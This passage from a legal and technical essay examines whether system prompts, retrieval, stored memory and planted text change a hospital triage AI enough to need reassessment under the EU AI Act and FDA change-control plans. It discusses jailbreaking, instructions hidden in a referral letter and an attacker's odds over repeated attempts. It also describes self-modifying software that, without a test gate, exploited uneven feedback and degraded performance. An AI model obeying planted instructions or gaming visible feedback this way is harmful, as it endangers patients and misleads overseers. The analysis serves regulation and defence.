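They choose the third approach and call it compute and consequence scanning. It is based partly on failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways a product could fail and ranks them by severity, frequency and ease of detection. A company can run the scan without the full testing that the first approach requires.

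Retrieval and system prompts involve no training, so only the scan matters for them. Hacker and Holweg conclude that an assistant that searches an ordinary company archive normally creates no major new risk, and neither do most system prompts, so both usually count as insubstantial modifications. Retrieval could be a substantial modification if it used documents from a nuclear oversight agency, and a system prompt could be one if it ordered the model to produce hate speech or deceive people.

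Hacker and Holweg treat the removal of a model's safeguards differently. Altering the weights that make a model refuse dangerous requests may take very little compute, but the model will then help people do things that its developer had tried to prevent. They consider this change typically substantial because such a small intervention increases risk so much.

The technique used still affects whether a modification counts as substantial. Their definition of jailbreaking includes adversarial prompts, but they call jailbreaking typically substantial only when it changes the model's internal parameters, and they say that substantial modifications generally involve such a change. This fits awkwardly with their statement that the test should depend on functional risk. A prompt that disabled the same safeguards as a parameter change would be presumed not to be substantial, though it might still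 count under the exception for major risks.

Their treatment of retrieval also shows how much the purpose of the test matters. In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves outdated instructions for heavy machinery, and workers could die as a result. Hacker and Holweg still class the retrieval as insubstantial. A model provider's tests would probably show that the assistant's answers matched the documents, without revealing the error in the documents. The mistake lies in how the system was built, and Hacker and Holweg leave it to liability law and the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

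Calling retrieval insubstantial therefore means only that it doesn't make the company a model provider. It doesn't settle whether a new sepsis protocol has modified the triage vendor's high-risk system. The paper's general idea of risk is easier to apply here, but it gives no clear answer for the vendor's new sentence. A modification would be substantial if it greatly increased any relevant risk, and the sentence doubles the overrating of minor cases. A change that worsens one risk would be excused if it reduced several others that matter more to the system's purpose, but the sentence reduces only one.

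### Random variation, odd answers and unwitting users

A language model can produce different outputs when nothing has changed, as Janiszewski and colleagues found in their repeated telephone triage runs. If every difference in output created a new system, the assistant could become a new system whenever a user resubmitted the same prompt.

Defenders of the view can reply that a system's behaviour is p(Y | X), the probability of each output Y given a context X. An unchanged assistant that ranks a patient first in nine runs out of ten will rank him second in the other. On this definition, its behaviour has changed only if those proportions shift.

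A single odd answer is not evidence of a new system either. The assistant underrated 8% of serious cases in the assessment it passed, so the assessors knew it would sometimes do the same in use. Such an error may still hurt someone and may require a report to the authorities.

The view is harder to defend when applied to ordinary users. Suppose the assistant's memory notes have raised the overall rate at which it underrates serious cases to 9.9%. A nurse corrects it once more, it saves a note, and the rate passes 10%. By Ferrario's conditions, the emergency department is now using a different system, which nobody has assessed, and neither the nurse nor the hospital knows this.

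If the law treated her correction as a modification by the hospital, the hospital would take over the provider's duties. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company in that position should also count as a manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, if it meets the directive's other conditions. Injured patients could then claim compensation from the hospital for defects in the part it had modified.

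On Monday someone deletes the note and the rate returns to 9.9%, so on this view the old system has apparently come back. A conformity assessment can't sensibly lapse on Friday and become valid again on Monday. Broader levels would not help, because the rate could still cross from one level to another. Ferrario's reference to a sustained decline helps more, since it suggests waiting to see whether the change lasts.

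### Persistence, generality and attribution

The objections suggest that a change in behaviour should count only if it persists, affects patients generally and has an identifiable cause. Each of these limits would affect the six triage cases differently.

| Case | Persists after the session? | Affects patients generally? | Identifiable cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nurse's question | No | No | Yes, her wording |
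| 2. Long conversation | No | Only that night's patients | Perhaps, by starting a fresh session |
| 3. New protocol | Yes | Yes, where the assistant retrieves it | Yes, the hospital's upload |
| 4. New system prompt | Yes | Yes, in every hospital | Yes, the vendor's edit |
| 5. Planted text | No, unless the assistant saves a note | No | Yes, the letter's author |
| 6. Stored memory | Yes | One group of patients | Only if someone kept copies of the notes |

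The technical literature offers some support for using persistence as a test for system change. Afdideh and colleagues sort 48 ways of adapting a trained model partly by how long the effect lasts. Unlike a user's prompt, a production system prompt or a retrieval store stays in the product under version control, and they class an update to either as "a system-level change event". They treat whether such an event requires a new assessment as a separate question that depends on the system's purpose and risks.

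Stored memory does not fit their scheme well. It lasts like a document store, but it grows without anyone issuing a new version, and their category for open-ended accumulation covers only changes to a model's parameters. Memory can also preserve the effects of another change after that change appears to have been undone. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers edited an AI agent's description of itself, let it build up 50 memory items and then restored the original description. The agent's behaviour did not simply return to normal. The memories may have carried the change forward, but the pilot never restored the description and cleared the memory together, so the way the researchers measured behaviour could also explain the result. A vendor that withdraws a bad system prompt should therefore check the notes that the assistant saved while the prompt was in use.

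**Generality** excludes single odd answers and most individual conversations. It is difficult to apply to the elderly patients in case 6, who are a small share of the department's patients but a group that the Act's concern with fundamental rights should cover. A fair version of this limit would require only that the change affect a whole class of patients, even if the average across all patients barely moves.

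Attributing changed behaviour to a modification requires a comparison. To decide who is liable for harm, Hacker and Holweg propose running both the original model and the modified one. If only the modified model produces the harmful output to a statistically significant extent, they treat the modification as the cause. A triage vendor could keep a reference copy of its assistant with the assessed prompt, the original documents and an empty memory, and run the same cases through this copy and the later version. This works only if someone has saved the later state too. Nannini and colleagues warn that engineers cannot tell drift from ordinary random variation without a record of the agent's memory and settings that they can replay.

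Identifying the cause doesn't settle who should be responsible for it. The nurse's corrections produced the notes in case 6, but the vendor decided that the assistant would save corrections and act on them. According to Hacker and Holweg, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which covers consumer products, excludes changes that end users make themselves. They think the AI Act's definition takes precedence where both laws apply, and that definition contains no such exclusion. A regulator could still protect the nurse by treating memory drift as the vendor's responsibility, because the vendor can limit, inspect or delete the notes.

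Considering a change's persistence and generality is compatible with the principle that legal duties should depend on what a system does. Both help to measure how much harm the change could cause, since an effect that lasts for months and reaches every patient is usually worse than one that ends with the session. Considering attribution partly departs from this principle, because a duty to reassess has to fall on a particular company. How the behaviour changed therefore matters too, even though the patient is no safer when nobody can trace the cause.

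With all three limits, the view can be applied to the system prompt, because the vendor can compare the old wording with the new before release. Adding the sepsis protocol would count as changing the system only if the assistant handled the new document badly, and the memory notes would count only if someone had been measuring the right patients. For changes that stay within the assessed level, Ferrario and Hatherley offer a lighter remedy, which is to tell users about those that should affect how much they rely on the system. Nurses could be told that the assistant is now more likely to treat cases as urgent, without anyone repeating the conformity assessment.

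Even so, the limits do not determine how large a change in behaviour must be to make the system a different one. In the triage example, the 5%, 10% and 25% boundaries came from the vendor's own documentation. Without such boundaries, a regulator who found that the assistant now underrated 9% of serious cases could not tell whether it was still the system that had passed.

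## The view that what was foreseen and tested in advance decides

A provider can set such boundaries before its product goes on sale. It can specify how the triage assistant's instructions, documents and memory may change, test the assistant under such changes, and set limits on its error rates. A later in-context change then does not count as a modification as long as the assistant stays within what the assessment covered.

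The assessed range consists of the configurations, inputs and performance limits that the original assessment covered. Let c be the assistant's configuration (its system prompt, document store and stored notes), A the set of configurations that the assessment allows, and e(c) the error rate on a set of test cases. A change from c to c′ stays within the range if

c′ ∈ A and e(c′) ≤ L

where L is a limit that the vendor fixed in advance. Both conditions matter. The vendor may have expected hospitals to load new sepsis protocols, but that does not help if the assistant misreads one and breaks the limit. And if a hospital loads paediatric protocols, good results on adult cases are irrelevant.

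On this middle view, neither frozen weights nor changed rankings settle the matter by themselves.

### Systems that continue to learn

The AI Act supports this view most clearly in Article 43(4), the binding counterpart of Recital 128. Changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A provider that writes only "the assistant may adapt to local practice" has predicted that the system will change but has not determined what the changes will be.

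It is unclear whether reading a context counts as learning, and the engineers' term "in-context learning" does little to settle the question. The assistant keeps nothing from a nurse's session once she closes it, so neither the reworded question in case 1 nor the long night shift in case 2 fits the exception well.

Stored memory fits the exception better, because an assistant that ranks patients differently after three months of corrections has, in everyday language, learned from experience. Nolte and colleagues read the Act's rule on feedback loops as limiting learning to changes in a model's parameters, which suggests that stored memory would not count. The purpose of the exception favours the wider reading, because a provider can describe and limit a growing file of notes in advance at least as easily as it can describe retraining. People can also read the notes, unlike a model's weights.

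This dispute has limited importance because Article 3(23) excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment, whether or not the system learned anything. When the vendor rewrites the system prompt, it would have to rely on this exclusion, since an engineer's edit is not learning under any definition.

If memory fell outside Article 43(4), the vendor could make the same argument about its notes. But the provider of a retrained system would then need to have *determined* its changes in advance, while the provider of a system with memory would need only to have *foreseen* them, even if the changes affected patients in the same way. Regulators could avoid this difference by treating a change as foreseen only if the provider had also set limits on it and tested it.

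Changes that occur during use fall into three groups:

- **Anticipated adaptation** is variation that the design provides for and the assessment covered, such as a different ranking in answer to a different question.
- **Continued learning** is a lasting change that comes from experience, such as the effect of stored notes. Article 43(4) exempts it if the provider determined it in advance.
- **Emergent drift** is a change that nobody planned and perhaps nobody noticed, such as the gradual fall of feverish patients down the list during a night shift.

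Nannini and colleagues locate the difficulty for AI agents in distinguishing anticipated adaptive behaviour from substantial modification. Which of these a change counts as depends on the vendor's preparation as well as on what happens in the hospital. Three months of notes are continued learning if the vendor set limits on them and tested the assistant within those limits, and drift if it did neither.

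Little official guidance exists on where to draw the boundary. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft European standard on risk management requires providers to consider how adaptive a system's behaviour is in operation when identifying its risks. But as of early 2026, the AI Office, the Commission's department for the Act, had published no guidance on behaviour that changes at run time.

### Predetermined change control plans

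American device law has a more detailed version of the same idea. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a maker can change a device without a new submission if the change is consistent with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) the FDA authorised along with the device.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write a plan for an AI device. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025, recommending a plan with the same three parts. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the 2025 version also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new submission.

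A plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists the changes the maker intends. In its 2024 text, the FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The maker gives a reason for each change and states how often it expects to make that change. It also specifies whether software will make the change automatically, and whether the change will apply in the same way to every device or only to those at particular sites. For automatic changes, the agency suggests defining boundaries that the software cannot cross.

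The modification protocol sets out how the maker will carry out and check each change, including the data, any retraining, the performance tests and the release of updates. The maker chooses its acceptance criteria beforehand and keeps the test cases away from the people developing the change. It compares the changed device with both the original version and the most recent one, so that small losses in performance cannot build up unnoticed across updates.

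In the last part, the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias, and explains how the tests control those risks. The maker also considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. That requirement matters for a system prompt because two sentences that are harmless separately may conflict.

The FDA requires every change in a plan to keep the device within its intended use. It thinks most changes to the indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for, would be too hard to assess in advance. Suitable changes include retraining the device to improve accuracy, adding a new source of the same kind of input, and improving its use in a subgroup of the original patients.

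One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that raises an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original's. In one scenario, the retrained model meets both criteria, so the maker releases it without a new submission. In another, the maker discovers that the retrained model can also predict instability. The plan contained no tests for prediction, so the maker needs a new submission before it can advertise this ability.

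If a change fails its criteria, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. It may repeat the test if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. Releasing a significant change anyway would deviate from the plan, which generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction. The maker also can't simply loosen the criteria afterwards, because a revised plan generally needs a new submission.

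Most makers of AI devices do not use PCCPs, according to a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* described in Eglovitch (2026), *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who wrote the letter, call this a missed opportunity to improve the devices. In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, an official stresses that the plans are optional. Some makers may be unwilling to commit to specific changes years ahead, and others may rarely change their devices enough to need a plan. Whatever the reason, regulators have less experience with these plans than the amount of guidance suggests.

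### A sample plan for the triage assistant

The FDA tailored many of its recommendations to machine learning and retraining, but the same structure can apply to text. The plan below covers two kinds of in-context change. Its numbers are illustrative and based on the earlier assumption that the assistant underrated 8% of serious cases and overrated 12% of minor ones at its original assessment.

| | Protocol documents | System prompt |
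|---|---|---|
| **Permitted change** | The hospital replaces an adult emergency protocol with a newer version | The vendor rewords its instructions on urgency or on the layout of explanations |
| **Outside the plan** | Protocols for children; documents that give the assistant a new task | New tools, data sources or patient groups; removal of a safeguard |
| **Test before use** | 1,000 serious and 1,000 minor cases, which clinicians first rescore under the new protocol | The same cases, with every current protocol loaded |
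| **Main risk** | The assistant misreads a new threshold | An instruction affects cases it was not meant for |
| **If a test fails** | The vendor blocks the document, records the result and warns the hospital | The vendor keeps the old prompt and records the result |

Three limits apply to both kinds of change:

- **Serious cases:** the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for underrating must be below 10%.
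- **Minor cases:** the assistant may overrate no more than 20%.
- **Patients over 75:** the assistant may underrate no more than 12% of the 200 serious cases in this group.

The number of test cases matters because of chance. If the assistant underrates 8% of 1,000 serious cases, the upper end of the interval is

0.08 + 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 1000) ≈ 0.097

or 9.7%, which passes. With only 400 cases it would be 10.7%, and an assistant that had not changed at all would fail.

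Suppose the vendor wants to add its sentence telling the assistant to choose the more urgent level when in doubt. Underrating falls to 4%, well within the limit, but overrating rises to 24%, so the change fails. The vendor can't release the sentence under the plan, even though the assistant would catch more serious cases. The vendor could still ask the FDA to clear the change separately.

A protocol that fails testing is harder to deal with. If the assistant misreads the new sepsis threshold, the vendor blocks the document and the assistant goes on ranking patients by guidance that the hospital's clinicians have abandoned. Keeping the old version is safe only if it is still good medicine. A better plan would be to switch off the ranking of patients with suspected sepsis until the vendor has fixed the problem.

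The FDA might also object to the second column. "Rewords its instructions on urgency" could describe thousands of different sentences, and the agency wants specific changes. The vendor might have to submit the exact alternative wordings.

The plan leaves out stored memory, which changes a little with every correction, so there is never a distinct update for the vendor to test. The vendor could create one by letting the assistant save notes but keeping them out of its context until a weekly batch had passed the same tests. Suppose 50 of the 200 serious cases in patients over 75 are falls with a hidden injury, and the notes raise the share of these that the assistant underrates from 8% to 28%, or from 4 patients to 14. The total underrated in the age group then rises from 16 to 26, which is 13% of the 200 cases, and the batch fails. But the tests catch the problem only because someone thought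 to include such falls.

### A gate between proposed changes and live use

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, tested a similar arrangement in a simulated credit business. The harness is what surrounds the model, including its written instructions, its rules for calling tools and the way its tasks fit together. The design keeps the weights fixed and lets software change only the harness. Each proposed change must pass a gate, an automatic test that records its decision in a tamper-evident log before the change goes live.

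The simulated pipeline handles alerts about company owners, such as a damaging news story, and flags or clears each one. Partway through, a supervisor reinterprets the rules. In one version, the ownership share that makes someone worth flagging rises from 25% to 40%. The pipeline now flags too many people, and the software starts to propose repairs. The gate accepts a repair if, on a set of past cases,

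g − 1.96 × SE(g) > 0 and r ≤ 0.005

Here g is the net reduction in the targeted kind of error, SE(g) is its standard error, and r is the share of previously correct cases that the repair gets wrong. A repair must therefore produce a real improvement and get no more than one in 200 previously correct cases wrong.

Over 90 runs, the software proposed 7,449 changes and the gate accepted 144. None of the 144 increased errors on a separate set of past cases. Akhtyamov also ran the software without the gate, letting it adopt any change that reduced the errors visible in recent work. It adopted 550 changes, and 309 of them made the pipeline worse. In 49 of the 90 runs, it ended up missing more than 10% of the people it should have flagged.

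The cause was uneven feedback. Analysts reviewed every flag but only 5% of the cleared cases, so they saw the false alarms but not most of the missed cases. The easiest way to reduce the visible errors was to flag fewer people. A triage assistant that learns from nurses' corrections could go wrong in the same way, because nurses are more likely to notice a minor case at the top of the list than a serious one near the bottom.

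When Akhtyamov scored the past cases under the old interpretation of the rules, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly the correct repair. Those repairs looked like mistakes under the old interpretation. Clinicians in the sample plan therefore have to rescore the test cases before they test a new sepsis protocol.

The gate could also be too strict. In the hardest condition, it rejected the correct repair 24 times, and only five of ten runs recovered. The simulation included random errors, and a large correct repair was bound to coincide with some of them. When Akhtyamov doubled the tolerance to one correct case in 100, all ten runs recovered and the gate still accepted nothing harmful.

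These results show that a gate can control changes drawn from a known list, but not yet that it can control a language model, because the simulation didn't contain one. A simple rule stood in for the AI agent, and a random search picked repairs from a fixed list that always included the right one. Akhtyamov also calls the absence of harmful changes a weak test, since the cases used for checking came from the same stream as those used by the gate.

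He argues that a provider could satisfy Article 43(4) by writing the permitted edits and the gate's rule into the technical documentation before sale. That is plausible if the permitted edits form a fixed list. A vendor that may put any sentence into a system prompt has no such list to document, though it could still document the rule.

### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

The FDA is asking how to control changes in devices that run on generative AI. It published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026 and invited comments until 19 October. The agency describes the document as a discussion paper that is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The agency also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers.

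According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA recognises that such devices can change through their prompts, retrieval strategies and guardrails as well as their models. It would evaluate the final device "as configured and intended to be deployed", not just the underlying model. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes that phrase from the FDA's discussion paper. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps makers obtain clearance and has campaigned for some of the paper's ideas. If the FDA adopted this approach, a vendor could hardly argue that its system prompt was outside the device.

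Before sale, the maker would test the device on up to ten groups of abilities, depending on its use and risk. The robustness tests would include reworded questions, inputs in a different order and long conversations. The tests of whether the device keeps to its task would include planted instructions and conversations that gradually steer it away from that task. A maker could therefore bring triage cases 1, 2 and 5 into the assessed range without listing every possible text.

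The FDA accepts that it "may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input", in a passage quoted by Digital Health Insights. It compares the device to a clinician, who isn't tested on every situation that might come up in practice. A weakness of this comparison is that examiners can fairly assume a doctor who recognises a heart attack will still recognise it when the question is phrased differently, but they have to test this with a language model.

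The results of these tests would serve as a baseline. After a change, the maker would repeat the tests against the same thresholds, which the FDA calls re-benchmarking. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that under current quality rules a design change triggers new verification after release, but generative AI may drift without any discrete change. The maker could therefore also repeat the tests at regular intervals to check for drift.

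The agency has not decided how much freedom makers should have between those dates. Arnold & Porter describe a range of possible controls, from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before each change, with PCCPs as one mechanism. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it.

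She also identifies a gap that affects the whole middle view. Acceptance criteria should follow from a device's design requirements, but the discussion paper does not explain how to write those requirements for a device whose outputs vary. The triage vendor has the same problem with L, because it can easily test against a 10% limit but somebody first has to justify that figure.

When the developer of the underlying model updates it, the weights change. This is not an in-context change, but it can invalidate earlier tests of every prompt and protocol. The triage vendor showed that its system prompt worked with the old weights θ, but the same prompt may have a different effect with new ones. The vendor has frozen its model at one version, but that protects it only as long as the developer keeps that version available.

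The FDA asks how device makers should detect and evaluate these updates. One of its ideas is a voluntary master file, in which the model's developer would give the agency confidential information that device makers could refer to in their submissions. The file could include a commitment to announce updates, though the FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose much. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate fixed versions and advance notice in their contracts. Akhtyamov's gate cannot prevent these updates either, because it controls only the harness, so he suggests regularly running a fixed set of prompts to detect changes in a hosted model.

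### Broad plans, narrow plans and attackers

A plan can be so broad that it authorises almost any change, including harmful ones that its numerical limits do not measure. Suppose the triage vendor could make any change to its system prompt that kept the three error rates within their limits. It could then tell the assistant to put patients who speak the local language first whenever two patients are equally urgent. Every urgency level would still be correct, so the change would pass all three tests, but other patients would wait longer for a non-medical reason.

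The FDA asks for a plan to list specific changes, and says that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of them. This depends on a sceptical reviewer, but a provider that carries out its own conformity assessment may be the only one to judge whether its plan is too broad.

A narrow plan has the opposite fault. Suppose the vendor lists ten optional sentences for the system prompt and twenty protocols that each exist in an old and a new version. That gives 2³⁰ possible configurations, or about a billion. The vendor can test only a small sample and has to assume that the rest behave similarly. Then a new infection appears, and the hospital needs its first protocol for it. The plan lets the hospital replace documents but not add them, so the new protocol is outside the plan.

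A change that falls outside the plan is not automatically a modification in law. Under the FDA's guidance, the maker applies the ordinary rules to decide whether the change needs a new submission. Under the AI Act, an unforeseen change is substantial only if it also affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A plan therefore works better as a safe harbour than as a definition, because it can show that certain changes are permitted, but the regulator needs another test for the rest.

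The vendor can foresee that someone will hide instructions in a referral letter, but it would make no sense to list the attack as a permitted change in its plan. The vendor can instead test in advance how well the assistant resists such letters.

Even a good test result offers limited comfort, because an attacker looks for the exception. Suppose the assistant ignores 98% of the planted instructions in its assessment. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, someone who sends 50 letters has a probability of

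1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

of getting at least one past it. An attacker who learns from each failure would do better than that.

Vendors can reduce the problem by limiting what the text can change. Innolitics describes UpDoc, a device the FDA cleared in December 2025, as having conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside. Six months later, the Congressional Research Service found no authorised generative AI device, so such hybrids evidently fall near the edge of the category. A triage assistant could likewise use a language model to read the letter and fixed rules to calculate the urgency. A hidden command to put the patient first would then trigger no rule, although false symptoms in the same white text still might.

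## How far context alone can change what a system does

The three views disagree partly about how much context can change what a system does, which is a factual question. If context can only steer a model slightly, treating a new prompt as ordinary use does limited harm. If context can do what retraining does, regulators need a reason to demand a new assessment for retraining but not for a new prompt. Engineers have run many experiments on this since 2025, mostly to find out which method works better or costs less, and a few resemble the triage cases.

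### In-context learning

Suppose an engineer shows a language model three patient notes, each followed by a made-up code: "crushing chest pain, K", "sprained ankle, M" and "fever and confusion, K". She then adds "cut finger" and lets the model continue. A capable model will probably write M, although nobody trained it on these codes. It infers the rule from the examples and stops following it once they leave the context.

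This ability is called in-context learning. It became widely known in 2020, when researchers demonstrated it in GPT-3 on a range of language tasks. The engineer could also teach the rule by fine-tuning, which runs examples through a training procedure that adjusts the model's weights. The model would then apply the codes without seeing any examples.

A model can learn from its context even though its weights stay fixed, and researchers have tried to explain how. Early theoretical work showed that simplified models could imitate a step of training while processing their input. A more general explanation followed in 2025.

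### Context as a temporary weight update

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model that has read a context gives the same output as one with slightly different weights that hasn't. The proof for a single layer needs only a little algebra.

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. An attention layer mixes information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector, and the next layer multiplies the result by a weight matrix W. If x is the current token and C is the context before it, the attention layer produces a(x) without the context and a(C, x) with it. The context therefore changes the next layer's output from W a(x) to W a(C, x).

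Now remove the context and look for a correction M to the weights that gives the same result:

(W + M) a(x) = W a(C, x)

Subtracting W a(x) from both sides gives

M a(x) = W (a(C, x) − a(x))

and one solution is

M = W (a(C, x) − a(x)) a(x)ᵀ / ‖a(x)‖²

The vector a(x)ᵀ is a(x) written as a row, and ‖a(x)‖² is the sum of its squared entries. When M multiplies a(x), the row times the column gives ‖a(x)‖², which cancels the denominator and leaves the required difference. The formula works unless a(x) is zero. Other matrices also work, but this one makes the smallest change to W and has no effect on vectors at right angles to a(x).

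Vectors in real models have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. Let W = [1 2; 0 1], where the semicolon separates the rows, and let a(x) = (1, 1) and a(C, x) = (3, 1).

- Without the context, the layer gives W a(x) = (3, 1).
- With the context, it gives W a(C, x) = (5, 1).
- The context adds (2, 0) to the attention output, and W turns that into (2, 0). Since ‖a(x)‖² = 2, the correction is M = [1 1; 0 0].
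- The corrected weights are W + M = [2 3; 0 1]. Applied to a(x) without the context, they give (5, 1), as required.

The same correction fails for a second input, x′. Suppose a(x′) = (1, −1), and the same context changes it to (1, 1). The layer should give (3, 1), but the corrected weights give (−1, −1), which is what the original weights give without context. This input needs its own correction, [2 −2; 1 −1].

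Dherin and colleagues checked the result on a ten-layer model trained on small regression problems, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. They also fine-tuned the model on the examples from its context. The fine-tuning steps pointed in much the same direction as the implied corrections and reduced the error similarly.

In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to the more complicated designs of commercial models, including the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. In one test, they asked Google's Gemma 3 for a Martian weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. A second copy received recalculated weights instead of the prompt, and it chose the same token as the first at every step. With less precise arithmetic, the agreement fell to 87.5%, but a more stable version of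 the calculation brought it back to 100%.

### Why the equivalence does not settle the legal question

The theorem is a good answer to a vendor whose only argument is that its weights are frozen, because an assistant with a new system prompt gives the same outputs as one with different weights.

But every context corresponds to some change in the weights, even a nurse typing "good morning", so the theorem cannot be used to distinguish contexts that modify a system from ordinary use. If it were the only test, every input would count as a modification and the conformity assessment would never end.

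Retrained weights, however, apply to every later input, while the implied correction applies to one token after one context. The model therefore needs a new correction for each token it writes, and none remains when the context is gone. No computer performs the implied weight change, which Dherin and colleagues describe as a different calculation that would have had the same result. The theorem gives a weight change to match any context, but it does not show that every retraining has a matching prompt.

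The correction's disappearance matters less with a system prompt. The prompt is supplied again before every answer, so its effect may last as long as that of retraining.

Engineers can also make the temporary change permanent. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) combined the corrections for many examples into one fixed patch and added it to the weights of a small Gemma 3 model. They then compared the patched model without the prompt to the original model with the prompt.

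| Task | Correct with the prompt | Correct with the patch alone |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translating French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Recalling 32 newly supplied facts | 100% | 91% |

The patched model did much worse at recalling new facts when the question had a different form from the examples used to calculate the patch. A fixed patch therefore only approximates the prompt, sometimes poorly.

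More recent tools do this for whole documents. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes a second network that reads a document once and produces an adapter for the main model. The main model can then answer questions about the document without having it in context. *Internalizer* (2026) develops the idea for very large models.

Suppose the triage vendor used such a tool for the hospital's protocols. Staff would upload the sepsis protocol as before, with a similar effect on the rankings, but the protocol would now be stored in an adapter, which Sun and colleagues count as part of the model. A rule based on whether weights had changed would treat this hospital differently from one whose assistant looks up the same file in a document store, and the staff might not know which kind of system they had. This is a more practical problem for such a rule than the theorem is.

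### Prompting compared with retraining

In practice, whether a prompt can do as much as retraining depends on the task and the model. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared its own method of improving prompts with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by adjusting its weights to favour successful attempts. In the GEPA method, a language model reads records of attempts and feedback, proposes a better prompt, and keeps the versions that score well.

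Reinforcement learning and prompt search both started from the same open model, Qwen3 8B, on six tasks such as answering questions from several documents. The average score rose from 45.2 to 48.9 with reinforcement learning and to 54.9 with the improved prompts. Reinforcement learning scored higher only on competition mathematics, by 38 to 32. It used 24,000 attempts per task, while the prompt search used about 1,800 to 7,100. None of the tasks was clinical, but the result shows that changing only the prompts can have a larger effect than changing the weights.

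Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, got a different result with artificial languages, which they used because no model could have been trained on them before. They gave 18 open models strings of symbols that followed a set of grammar rules, either as training data or as examples in the prompt. They tested whether each model could tell new valid strings from strings with a single error. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Every model scored above 0.99 when fine-tuned on enough examples, such as 512. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, average scores for the model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78.

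Fine-tuning also outperformed in-context learning in most models when both methods had the same number of examples. However, the two did equally well on related languages with slightly different rules. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, and larger ones may learn better from context.

Clinical results are mixed too. According to *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, a general model using Medprompt, an earlier and elaborate prompting method, could match or beat specialised medical fine-tuning on standard exams. In *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026) used the GEPA method to rewrite prompts for detecting medical errors. On 925 test notes, some of which contained an error, a rewritten prompt raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.9% to 78.5%, close to the better of two doctors, who scored 79.6% and 71.6%. The two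 smallest models tested did not improve. The study did not fine-tune any model for comparison.

Shin, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning in *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Parkinson Disease Diagnosis*. On data from 122 people, their best prompt with examples and their fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini both scored 0.987 out of 1. However, they chose the best prompt using the same test data, which favours prompting. Fine-tuning clearly outperformed prompting in *PVminerLLM* (2026), where models had to extract detailed information from patients' own writing and label it in a fixed format. Adding examples to the prompt helped, but the prompted models still missed much of the information.

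These results suggest that prompts work best when a capable model already has the relevant knowledge and needs better instructions. Telling a triage assistant to be more cautious is that kind of change, so the example of the two vendors who reach the same behaviour in different ways is realistic. A rule that covered only retraining would miss some large changes, even if no vendor chose prompting to avoid it.

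### A triage prompt that reversed the errors

The closest real experiment to case 4 comes from South Korea. In *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) gave several commercial models 1,057 real triage conversations from three hospitals. The models had to separate urgent patients from less urgent ones, and the researchers used the triage nurses' decisions as the correct answers. The data did not include the most critical patients.

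The first prompt only told the models to classify patients on the national triage scale. The second added one example for each level and told the models to infer severity when information such as vital signs was missing. It also told them to minimise the risk of underrating a patient when they were still unsure, which is nearly the same as the vendor's new sentence. The published error rates for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, correspond to these numbers of patients:

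| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients it missed, out of 761 | 244 | 82 |
| Less urgent patients it marked urgent, out of 296 | 33 | 198 |
| Overall accuracy | 73.8% | 73.5% |

The model's weights did not change, and the researchers had set its random variation as low as its settings allowed. The second prompt cut missed urgent patients by two thirds and multiplied false alarms by six, while overall accuracy hardly changed. This shift is larger than the one in the hypothetical vendor example, where a sentence halved one type of error and doubled the other. The second prompt overrated 67% of the less urgent patients, so the sample change control plan, which limits overrated minor cases to 20%, would have blocked it.

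Lee and colleagues changed several things at once, so the cautious instruction may account for only part of the effect. Other models responded differently, and GPT-4.1 did not become more accurate.

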